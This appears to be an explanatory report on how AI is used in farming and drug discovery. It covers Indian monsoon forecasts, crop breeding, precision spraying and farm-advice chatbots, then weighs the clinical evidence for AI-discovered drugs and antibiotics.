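Roughly half of India's cropland depends on rain alone, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). Farmers there sow when the summer monsoon rains arrive. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, they can lose the seedlings and have to buy seed again. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season.

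The India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe a system for forecasting the local date in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They define the start of the rains as the first substantial five-day wet spell that isn't followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. AI weather models can't predict rainfall far enough ahead to show directly whether such a dry spell will follow.

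The system therefore combines two AI models with more than a century of rainfall records. Google's NeuralGCM uses physics for the large movements of the atmosphere and a neural network for other processes, while the European weather centre's AIFS learned entirely from data. The system uses the records to estimate the chance that the rains will start in each coming week, given that they haven't started yet. In one area, the rains have historically had only a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June, because they have usually begun by then. If they haven't begun by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%.

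A regression then combines the AI models' rainfall forecasts with these chances. A predicted wet spell is stronger evidence that the rains are starting if it comes at a time of year when they usually last. Farmers receive the chance that the rains will start for each of the next four weeks, instead of a single date, so a farmer with a second income can take a risk that a poorer neighbour would avoid.

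In tests on 2000–2024, the combined system's one-week forecasts had about 15% less error than forecasts based on the updated records. The advantage shrank at longer range but lasted to four weeks. Beyond one week, the AI models alone weren't reliably better than the records, so sending out their raw forecasts might have left some farmers worse informed.

India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. That year was a good test of the system because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the stall. University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes farmers getting up to four weeks' notice, but many got less. In 7 of the 28 map squares covered, the rains had started, by Aitken and colleagues' definition,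 before the first message went out. Each square was about 200 kilometres across, so one forecast covered villages where the rains could start on quite different days.

AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports telephone surveys in two states in which 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than one year's harvest, since a flood can ruin a sensible choice. But farmers misled by a bad forecast also change their plans, so this test works only if the forecast is accurate and farmers understand it. Arun Shanker, a crop scientist in Hyderabad quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), warned that predicting the monsoon's start too early can kill seedlings and waste the season. He also wanted the messages to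 include soil moisture and heat stress.

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own forecasts, which combine AI with conventional weather models, as Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reported. They cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) up to four weeks ahead. The government put the error at about four days, but it gave that figure before the system had run for a season.

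In 2026, the IMD's separate forecast for Kerala was wrong by nine days. In July, Shagun (2026) reported in *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable* that summer sowing was 16% below the previous year's level. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, had left many districts short of rain. A perfect forecast could have saved some farmers there the cost of seed, but they would still have lacked rain for their crops.

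Other countries are adopting the approach. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago programme, announced a collaboration with Ethiopia's weather service in March 2026. The AI models can run on a laptop, which suits a weather service without a supercomputer. Many African countries have shorter rainfall records than India, but Aitken and colleagues found that the combined system lost little accuracy with fewer years of data.

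### What farmers did with a forecast in Telangana

The best evidence on the value of such forecasts is a randomised trial in Telangana, in southern India (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025, *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*). The trial used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany instead of the AI system, so it measures the value of a good forecast rather than the quality of AI.

The researchers worked with about five farmers in each of 250 villages. In May 2022, before planting, they asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when the rains were likely to arrive. They then offered the forecast in about 100 randomly chosen villages, offered insurance against late rains in about 50, and used the remaining 100 or so for comparison.

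The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rains, because later rains usually mean poorer harvests, and good news for those who had expected late rains. Two weeks later, farmers' expectations in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the monsoon's true start date than those in the comparison villages.

The table compares farmers in forecast villages with farmers elsewhere who began with similar expectations. Chance could easily explain the results marked "unclear".

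| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Farm spending | Harvest | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rains (forecast was bad news) | −22% | −9% (unclear) | −25% | −$401 |
| Average rains | −3% (unclear) | −4% (unclear) | −16% (unclear) | −$119 (unclear) |
| Late rains (forecast was good news) | +21% | +31% | +22% (unclear) | −$65 (unclear) |

Farmers who got good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop, such as cotton. They didn't earn more from farming, perhaps because floods in July damaged many of the crops they had spent extra money on. Among farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news harvested 57% more than similar farmers without the forecast. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and even in this group the rise in profit was too uncertain to rely on.

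Bad news was less clearly helpful. The farmers who cut back earned about $400 less from their farms than similar farmers who never saw the forecast. They earned about $80 more from other businesses, though chance could explain that. Planting less may still have been sensible because it limits losses in a bad season, and one average monsoon isn't enough to measure the value of that protection.

Across all the farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%. But total harvests didn't clearly change, because some farmers planted less while others planted more.

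The forecast didn't noticeably change the expectations of other farmers in the same villages, so a government that wants farmers to use a forecast probably needs to send it to each of them directly. Farmers were also willing to pay very little for the forecast, which makes it hard to sell.

### Breeding better crops

Breeders cross good plants, grow the offspring and keep the best as parents for the next round. Measuring a plant's yield takes at least one harvest, and usually several, because the weather differs from year to year.

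Genomic selection lets breeders choose parents before that harvest. They first grow a few hundred plants, measure the yields and read each plant's DNA at thousands of points, called markers. A model estimates how much each marker raises or lowers the yield. To judge a new seedling, breeders read its DNA and add up the estimated effects:

predicted worth = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + x₃b₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a marker the seedling carries, and b is the estimated effect of one copy. If each copy of one marker adds 10 kilograms per hectare and each copy of another subtracts 5, a seedling with two copies of the first and one copy of the second gains 15 kilograms per hectare in predicted yield.

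These predictions are usually less accurate than good field trials, but they save so much time that breeders can still progress faster. The standard formula for a breeding programme's progress is:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L

In this formula, i is how strictly the breeder selects, r is how closely the estimates match the plants' true genetic worth, σ is how much the plants differ genetically, and L is the number of years per round. Suppose field trials give an r of 0.7 with five-year rounds, and genomic selection gives an r of 0.4 with one-year rounds. If i and σ are the same, genomic selection makes progress nearly three times as fast.

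This has worked at scale in dairy farming. Bulls produce no milk, so breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters were producing before they could judge his genetic value. Genomic selection let them choose bulls as calves. García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the age at which American Holstein bulls fathered the next generation of breeding bulls had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half. The yearly genetic gain in milk production had risen by 50–100%.

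Crops have shown smaller gains. In African maize trials published in 2015, Beyene and colleagues bred hybrids using several rounds of crossing guided by genomic selection. Under drought, these hybrids yielded about 7% more than conventionally bred ones. Breeders can't repeat the crossing indefinitely without new field trials, because each round reshuffles the DNA, which makes the old estimates less accurate.

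How much of this progress to credit to AI is debatable. Geneticists proposed genomic selection in 2001, and the usual models are close to ordinary regression. A 2021 review by Montesinos-López and colleagues found no strong evidence that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, predicted better than the simpler models. Breeding programmes often have measurements from only a few thousand plants, which favours simple models. Newer AI may do better where it can combine genetic data with weather records and drone photographs.

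AI could make a more distinctive contribution to gene editing, in which scientists change a plant's DNA at chosen places, by helping them predict which changes will be useful. In 2024 researchers described AgroNT, a model trained on the DNA of 48 plant species, and used it to predict the effects of more than 10 million possible mutations in cassava. Nobody could grow that many plants, so even a rough ranking of the mutations is useful. But the model predicts how mutations affect the way genes work, not how they affect the harvest. Scientists still have to edit cells, grow them into whole plants and test those plants in a field. India's first two gene-edited rice varieties, announced in 2025, used genes already identified through ordinary genetics.

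Suppose a new variety needs five years of crossing and selection, three years of field trials, and two years for official approval and seed production. If AI and genomic selection cut the first stage to two years, the variety is ready in seven years instead of ten. Breeders could instead use the three years saved for more rounds of crossing and release a better variety after ten years. Either way, they would still need field trials to check that the variety copes with dry years, wet years and local diseases.

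Farmers then have to switch to the new seed. Abate and colleagues found that the maize varieties farmers were growing in 13 African countries in 2013 were 15 years old on average. Cutting three years from breeding would help those farmers less than getting them an existing variety ten years sooner.

### Spraying only the weeds

Farmers usually spray weedkiller over a whole field, including the bare soil between the weeds. A camera-guided sprayer has cameras along its long arms. As it drives, an AI model distinguishes weeds from crops in the images, and the sprayer opens only the nozzles above the weeds.

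John Deere, the American company that makes See & Spray, reported that its customers used the system on about five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of the weedkillers it aims at weeds by nearly half. In a 2024 trial on 415 acres of soybeans, Iowa State University measured an average saving of 76%, with a range of 44% to 91% across fields. The saving depends on how weedy the field is, because the sprayer has to treat nearly all of the ground if weeds cover it.

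The effect on yields is smaller and less certain. Weedkiller can slightly damage the crop, and Deere, which sells the sprayer, says that spraying less raised soybean yields by about 2 bushels per acre on average, roughly 4% of a typical American harvest. But if the sprayer misses small weeds, they could lower the yield or leave more seeds for the following year.

These machines pay off mainly on large farms. Suppose a farmer spends $75 per hectare on weedkiller, the cameras save half of that, and the manufacturer charges $12.50 per hectare for the software. The farmer gains $25 per hectare, so if the cameras cost $15,000 a year to own, they pay for themselves only above 600 hectares. Farmers in the comparison villages in Telangana planted about 2 hectares each, so the same saving would be worth about $50 a year to them.

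Small farmers could gain if a contractor bought the sprayer and sprayed hundreds of farms for a fee, as contractors already do with tractors. But large machines lose time on small, irregular fields, and many of the poorest farmers weed by hand. For those farmers, AI would save labor rather than weedkiller, and only if a cheap weeding machine existed.

### Farm advice by phone

Governments usually employ too few extension officers, who advise farmers. In *Harnessing AI for Efficiency*, a World Bank study, Martins Neto (2025) cites a recommended ratio of one officer for every 750 farmers, but Ghana has one for every 10,000. A chatbot can answer at any hour, and Martins Neto reports that Farmer.Chat, built by the non-profit Digital Green, could cut the cost of advice from $35 to 35 cents per farmer.

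Older phone services that gave farmers digital advice raised yields by about 4%, according to a 2019 review in *Science* by Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach that combined trials from Africa and India. Some individual results are higher, such as a 10.5% rise in Ugandan maize yields. Martins Neto credits text-message reminders for that rise, but the original study attributed it to short training videos and found little evidence that the reminders added anything. The difference matters for chatbots because a video can show a farmer how to do something unfamiliar, while a text message mostly repeats advice.

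Chatbots can answer many farming questions correctly. GPT-4 scored 93% on agronomists' certification exams in 2023, and newer models are much stronger. Exam questions contain the facts needed to answer them, but a farmer may say only that the leaves are turning yellow, which could mean too little nitrogen, too much water or a virus.

Tests on real plants are more informative. In 2020, Mrisho and colleagues tested Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases from photos of leaves. It was right 65% of the time from a single leaf, compared with 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. Checking six leaves raised its accuracy to 74–88%. This helps a farmer who would otherwise guess, but a correct diagnosis saves the crop only if the farmer can do something about the disease.

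Most studies of chatbots measure use or satisfaction. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a study of 800 farmers, satisfaction was high. Collis and colleagues also published sets of questions with model answers, so developers can test their chatbots on what small farmers need to know.

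*Kissan-Dost* (2026) compared two ways of giving farmers readings from soil sensors. Farmers had a dashboard for 15 days and largely stopped using it by the second week. They then had a WhatsApp chatbot for 15 days and used it nearly every day. Sending advice through an app people already use seems sensible, but farmers always got the chatbot after the dashboard, and its novelty may have increased their use of it.

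The most promising figures on yield and income come from a chilli-growing pilot in the Indian district of Khammam. Martins Neto reports that over 18 months yields rose by 21%, pesticide use fell by 9% and farmers' net income per acre doubled. But the farmers got soil tests, AI-based quality grading and an online marketplace as well as a chatbot, so the chatbot's effect can't be separated from the rest. Good weather or high chilli prices could also explain part of the improvement.

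Few randomised trials have yet measured what a chatbot does to yields or income, and none of these studies is one. According to Martins Neto, nobody had measured Farmer.Chat's effect on yields, and it had reached only 15,000 farmers. It cost 35 cents per farmer. An average harvest in the Telangana trial's comparison villages was worth about $2,400, so a gain of 0.02% would be enough to cover that cost. But one piece of bad advice could lose a farmer far more than 35 cents, so a trial should measure harm as well.

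Having people check the advice might reduce that risk. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a Ghanaian study, an AI drafts the advice and an extension officer approves it. The 36 farmers surveyed said this increased their trust, and most thought the service had saved much of their crop. The study presents this as proof that unchecked AI advice is less credible, but the opinions of 36 people are too little evidence for that. Ghana's shortage of officers would also make checking difficult. If each officer's 10,000 farmers asked one question a month and each answer took two minutes to check, each officer would need 333 hours a month, about two full-time jobs.

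### What small farms lack

Farmers often need money to act on advice, even when it is correct. Telangana farmers who got good news from the forecast spent an average of $442 more than similar farmers without it. A farmer who has no savings and can't borrow at a reasonable rate can't increase spending like that. Credit also affects how much farmers earn from a harvest. In a Kenyan trial, Burke, Bergquist and Miguel found that loans at harvest time let farmers store their maize and sell it later at a higher price, with a return of nearly 30% on the money lent.

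A lack of fertiliser or water often limits farmers more than a lack of knowledge. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use about 20 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare, less than a fifth of the world average. Many already know that more would help, but bad roads can make a bag cost far more in a remote village than at the port. The same roads lower the price traders pay for crops. AI can calculate how much water a field needs, but the farmer needs a pump or a canal to supply it.

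One Acre Fund, a non-profit, tackles several of these problems in East Africa by giving farmers loans, delivering seed and fertiliser close to their homes and training them. Deutschmann and colleagues found that its programme in Kenya raised maize yields by 26% and profits by 17%. The yield gain is several times the 4% average for digital advice, although the trials covered different places and crops. This difference suggests that AI advice would help farmers more as part of such a programme than by itself.

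Language, trust and phone reception also limit who benefits. India's 2025 monsoon messages went out in five languages, which left out many farmers. Voice services help people who can't read, but the service has to recognise the speech, translate it and translate the answer back. If each step is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time. Farmers in the *Pezego-HITL* study asked for voice questions and for local languages such as Twi, and named poor phone reception as their main difficulty. Better AI will probably improve the translation, but areas with poor reception will still need phone masts.

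### Producing more food and ending hunger

The world already produces enough calories for everyone, around 3,000 per person per day before household waste. People go hungry mainly because they can't afford food or can't reach it. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had more food in 1943, when a famine killed perhaps three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Prices had risen far faster than the wages of rural labourers. Historians dispute Sen's harvest figures, but his point that people can starve because their incomes are too low to buy food is widely accepted. In wars such as Sudan's, armed groups also block roads and drive farmers off their land, and better seed can't solve either problem.

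Higher production still helps by making food cheaper, but not every farmer gains. As an invented example, suppose half the farmers in a region adopt an AI tool and each harvests 20% more. The region's total harvest rises by 10%, and the price falls by 12%. Farmers with the tool earn about 6% more from their crops, while those without it earn 12% less. The price would fall less if good roads let farmers sell elsewhere. If large farms adopt AI first, small farmers who sell the same crop could end up poorer. But many small farmers buy more food than they sell, so they would gain from lower prices, as would landless labourers and poor families in cities.

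## Can AI find medicines and vaccines faster, and do they work in people?

AI can now help companies find promising drugs faster, but it is still unclear whether those drugs are more likely to help patients. As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress within a decade is therefore based mostly on laboratory results.

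A new drug normally goes through three rounds of trials. Phase 1 tests its safety, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests that benefit in larger groups, often of thousands.

### Where AI enters the search

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Researchers start by choosing the protein, which they call the target. AI can rank thousands of possible targets by combining data from diseased tissue with published research. This choice matters because even a well-designed drug won't help patients if its target doesn't drive their disease.

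Designers then need the target's shape to make a molecule that fits it. Working out one protein's structure in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts structures from the sequence of a protein's building blocks, and by 2024 its public database held more than 214 million predictions. But AlphaFold often misplaces 7–20% of the side chains, the small groups of atoms that a drug may have to touch (Khairil, Benny and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Drug Discovery*).

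Proteins also move, and some pockets open only when a drug binds there. The best-known example is KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers. The pocket that led to the first KRAS drugs does not appear in the protein's usual structure, and chemists discovered it with a molecule that bound there. Newer AI models predict how a protein and a drug fit together. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes a test of such models on structures released after their training. The models mostly reproduced arrangements from their training data, so they are least reliable for the most original drugs.

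Generative models can propose molecules to fit a drug target's structure. Other models predict whether a molecule will dissolve, how quickly the liver will break it down and whether it is likely to be toxic, so chemists can make dozens of molecules instead of thousands.

AI can also help choose patients for a trial by searching medical records for those most likely to benefit. Suppose a drug works in half the people with a disease. If researchers could pick out that half, the average benefit in the trial would double and they would need about a quarter as many patients. But they would have to screen two people for each one they enrolled, and would learn little about whether the drug helps anyone else.

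Khairil and colleagues estimate that AI cuts the time needed to choose a target and find a first molecule by 30–70%. Elsewhere in the review, they give 50–80% for early discovery and warn that such figures come from companies or models. AI plausibly speeds up this work, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the best test so far because AI helped choose its target as well as design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. About 5 million people have it, and they typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to Respiratory Therapy. Existing drugs slow the scarring but can't reverse it.

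The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine began by using AI to rank possible drug targets. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) explain in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the software combined data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, trials and grant applications. The team limited the search to new targets among kinases, a family of proteins that drugs can often block, and the software ranked one called TNIK first. Nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this disease, though scientists had already linked it to several processes that cause scarring.

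Ren and colleagues had checked the software by training it on older data and seeing whether it could predict which targets drug companies later pursued. This is a weak test of whether a target will work in patients, because most targets that companies pursue lead to failed drugs.

A second program then designed molecules to fit TNIK, whose structure other researchers had already measured. The early designs attached tightly to TNIK, but they broke down quickly in liver extracts, barely dissolved, and interfered with enzymes that process other medicines. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib.

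The work took about 18 months from the start of the target search to the choice of a candidate drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives 3 to 5 years as the usual time, which implies a saving of 1.5 to 3.5 years. That probably overstates the time AI saves, since it compares one company's most successful project with an industry norm. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then found the drug safe enough for further testing.

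In the phase 2a trial, a small trial mainly about safety, doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. They also measured how much air each patient could forcibly breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the top dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

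This result is encouraging because lungs normally only get worse in this disease, but it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the top dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. The difference between the groups, calculated roughly from these intervals, is about 119 millilitres, with an interval from just below zero to about 250. Seven patients on the top dose had serious medical problems of any kind, compared with three on placebo, a difference that could also be due to chance. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

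Even clear proof that rentosertib works wouldn't show that the software picked the right target. At higher concentrations, the drug also blocks several other proteins involved in scarring, and some of the benefit could come from blocking those.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first phase 3 patient had received rentosertib. The company plans to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres with either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and to compare how fast their lung capacity declines. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the main results are due in October 2029, according to the trial registry. Each patient takes part for only about a year, so recruitment accounts for much of the three-year wait.

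Insilico announced its candidate in February 2021, so the target search must have started in 2019. If phase 3 succeeds and approval follows in 2030, the whole process will have taken about 11 years. If the search for a candidate had taken the usual 3 to 5 years, the total would have been 12.5 to 14.5 years. AI would then have made the process about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, close to what the speed-up formula gives when trials take most of the time.

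A conventionally designed drug may reach patients before rentosertib. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant met its main goal in October 2026, in a phase 3 trial of about 1,255 people with the same disease. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but twice that dose did not. If results can be that uneven in such a large trial, rentosertib's comparison of 18 patients with 17 is weak evidence. If doctors can already prescribe admilparant in 2030, rentosertib will help only to the extent that it improves on admilparant or works alongside it.

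### Zasocitinib and the label "AI drug"

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

The evidence for zasocitinib is far stronger than for rentosertib. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) describes two phase 3 trials with a total of 1,801 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30–32% on an older pill and 11–13% on placebo. Serious side effects were rare but more common with zasocitinib (3%) than with placebo (less than 1%).

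Takeda, the developer of zasocitinib, also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. In the trial of 606 patients, 36.5% of those taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, in *EADV 2026*). This kind of comparison is more useful to patients than a placebo trial because it helps them decide whether to switch.

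AI's share of the credit is less clear. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations of how molecules fit TYK2. Dermatology Times describes the result as AI-assisted design, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. TYK2 was also a known target, so computers helped chemists find a better molecule for it rather than a new way to treat psoriasis.

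Zasocitinib has succeeded in several phase 3 trials and will probably be approved in 2027, which would make it the first approved AI drug if it counts as one. No other AI drug has succeeded in phase 3 yet. Nimbus has already sold zasocitinib to Takeda, so it has less reason to call the drug AI-designed than companies that are still raising money have for theirs.

The next phase 3 results should come in late 2028 or early 2029, from two trials of GB-0895, each planned for 786 people. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise this asthma antibody, which patients would need only every six months. GB-0895 also has a known target, so success would be better evidence that AI can improve molecules than that it can find new causes of disease.

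### Safe drugs that didn't work

Recursion, an American company, developed REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain can bleed. Software helped to identify the drug by comparing images of diseased cells treated with known compounds. REC-994 made the cells look healthier. In a phase 2 trial of 62 patients, it met its main goal, which was safety, and brain scans after a year gave weak evidence that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. Rentosertib's phase 2a result is similarly preliminary, and comes from a trial that was only slightly larger and treated patients for a much shorter time.

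Verge Genomics used AI to find the target for VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The target came from data on human tissue, which should be a better guide than mice, but the drug still failed to get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Nearly every drug that companies have tried for ALS has failed, so this result is weak evidence about AI in general, but it does show that human data don't guarantee a good target.

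AI-discovered drugs can also fail because of safety concerns. Mao and Yan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, cite a psychiatric drug whose development stopped in phase 1 for this reason.

### How often AI drugs succeed

In the best-known count, from 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1 trials completed by the end of 2023, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2. The FDA's figures for drugs in general are about 70% and 33%.

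Ten drugs are too few to measure a success rate. If 4 of 10 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is more informative, but its plausible range, 68% to 97%, still includes the ordinary rate. The drugs developed with AI may also have been of different types from those behind the ordinary rate. A company that makes a new version of a well-understood drug should expect few surprises in phase 1, whether or not it uses AI.

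More recent assessments agree with this picture but don't make it much more precise. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs still tend to do better in phase 1 and that the advantage may not last. Khairil and colleagues estimate that an AI-assisted drug entering trials has a roughly 8–12% chance of approval, about the same as other drugs. This estimate is uncertain because so few AI drugs have completed phase 3. Stańczak and Niazi likewise conclude that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate in trials.

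AI is likely to improve drug safety before efficacy. Many safety problems come from the molecule itself, such as liver damage or a disrupted heart rhythm. Chemists have tested thousands of molecules for these effects in cells and animals, which gives AI plenty of data to learn from. Phase 1 trials are also short and often involve healthy people, so a drug can pass even if it doesn't treat the disease.

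A drug's efficacy depends heavily on whether its target drives the disease in people. The best evidence on that comes from phase 2 and phase 3 trials, but each trial takes years and may test only one target, and companies don't always publish failed trials. AI models therefore have few examples to learn from, and results in mice are a poor substitute.

### What better odds would change

The table starts with 100 drugs entering trials and uses the FDA's rates for phases 1 and 2 and the 58% average success rate that Teslo gives for phase 3.

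| Scenario | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Succeed in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 100 | 70 | 23 | 13 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 88% | 100 | 88 | 29 | 17 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 66% | 100 | 70 | 46 | 27 |

Doubling the phase 2 success rate doubles the number of drugs that get through trials. The FDA gives a much lower success rate for phase 3, 25–30%, which would reduce the totals to about 6 and 13 but leave their ratio the same. Better safety alone increases the number of successes by only about a quarter, and perhaps less, because drugs that pass phase 1 only because of AI may not work in phase 2.

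None of this shortens any trial, and phase 3 still lasts one to four years. Doubling the number of phase 3 trials would also double the patients and money needed for them, though fewer of the earlier trials would be wasted.

Doubling the phase 2 success rate would also be hard. Usually, 67 of every 100 drugs fail in phase 2. Mao and Yan attribute 50–60% of these failures (34–40 drugs) to drugs that don't work and about 30% (20 drugs) to safety problems. To double the number of successes from 33 to 66, AI would have to prevent 33 failures. Removing every safety problem would prevent at most 20, so AI would also have to make at least 13 ineffective drugs work or replace them with better ones.

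Better targets could plausibly do that. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval when human genetics supported the link between their target and the disease. The study compared past drugs and was not an experiment, but it suggests that choosing targets well can matter as much as assumed in the table. Researchers can look up much of this genetic evidence without AI, so AI would have to find good targets they would otherwise have missed.

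### Can agents change the odds?

Optimists reply that these success rates come from older AI tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico chose rentosertib before chatbots were widely used. Today's agents can read the literature, propose a hypothesis, plan an experiment, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Optimists argue that if agents can run that whole cycle, the record of tools that did one step at a time is a poor guide to future success rates.

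FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, gave an early demonstration in 2025 with Robin. Its AI agents looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. They suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. People did the laboratory work, and the agents analysed the data and planned the next round of experiments. The agents settled on ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use to treat glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months, but the evidence came from cells in a dish.

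In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a cycle with less human involvement, in which GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells and an automated laboratory ran them and returned the results. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the system cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The optimists' case is also supported by the TasteVal study, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

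These results are good evidence that agents can speed up the laboratory stage, but much weaker evidence about phase 2, because all of these experiments produced clear results quickly. An agent can learn from thousands of protein reactions in a few months, but it can't run thousands of trials in people with lung disease. So it has to predict which laboratory results will carry over to patients, which drug developers have often got wrong.

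The optimists are right that the present count can't show what newer AI will do, but results from newer AI will take years. Rentosertib took a little over five years to go from the start of its target search to phase 2a results. At that pace, a drug that AI agents began looking for in December 2026 would have phase 2a results in early 2032. Tests of an existing drug such as ripasudil could produce results sooner, because doctors already know a lot about its safety.

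### Antibiotics and vaccines with weak markets

AI is better suited to finding antibiotics than most other medicines, because researchers can test a compound on the target microbe in a dish and see within a day whether it stops the microbe from growing.

In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a model on about 2,300 compounds that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The model searched about 6,000 existing compounds and picked out halicin, which chemists had investigated as a diabetes treatment. Halicin cured mice of infections that resist many antibiotics. By 2025, the MIT team was using generative AI to design new antibiotics. From more than 36 million computer-generated candidates, they had 24 made, and seven of those killed bacteria selectively. The two best, NG1 and DN1, worked in mice.

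AI has also helped with snakebite, which kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly in poor rural areas. In 2025, a team led by researchers at the University of Washington reported using AI to design small proteins that block toxins in cobra venom. The proteins protected mice and should be cheaper to make than today's antivenoms, which manufacturers collect from immunised horses.

| Candidate | Aimed at | What the computer did | Stage reached in published work |
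|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin | Drug-resistant bacteria | Picked it from existing compounds | Mice |
| NG1 | Gonorrhoea | Designed the molecule | Mice |
| DN1 | MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium | Designed the molecule | Mice |
| Toxin-blocking proteins | Cobra bites | Designed the proteins | Mice |
| Pfs48/45 vaccines | Malaria | AlphaFold helped to map the target, after design had begun | Early human trials |
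| SKYCovione | COVID-19 | Physics-based software designed the vaccine's particle | Approved in South Korea in 2022 |

The malaria vaccines in the table would stop mosquitoes from picking up the parasite and passing it on. AlphaFold gave Oxford researchers a clearer view of the protein these vaccines imitate, which may help them design better versions.

SKYCovione succeeded in trials, but by the time South Korea approved it, most people there had already received other vaccines. Its manufacturer paused production within months because of low demand. As with zasocitinib, much of the computing behind the vaccine relied on physics rather than modern AI.

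Demand is a bigger problem for antibiotics. Doctors try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and the patients who get it usually take it for only days or weeks. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in 2018, sold less than $1 million of it that year and went bankrupt in 2019. Patients may take a psoriasis pill, by contrast, for years. Takeda expects its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, to earn $3 billion to $6 billion a year at its peak if regulators approve it for all the diseases under study, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* (2025).

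Cheaper discovery does little to change this. Suppose a company expects to spend $50 million finding an antibiotic and $300 million on trials, and to earn $100 million from selling it. It would lose $250 million. If AI made the discovery free, the company would still lose $200 million. To make such drugs worth developing, someone else has to pay for the trials or guarantee to buy the product. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit, paid for and ran the phase 3 trial of zoliflodacin, a gonorrhoea drug found without AI.

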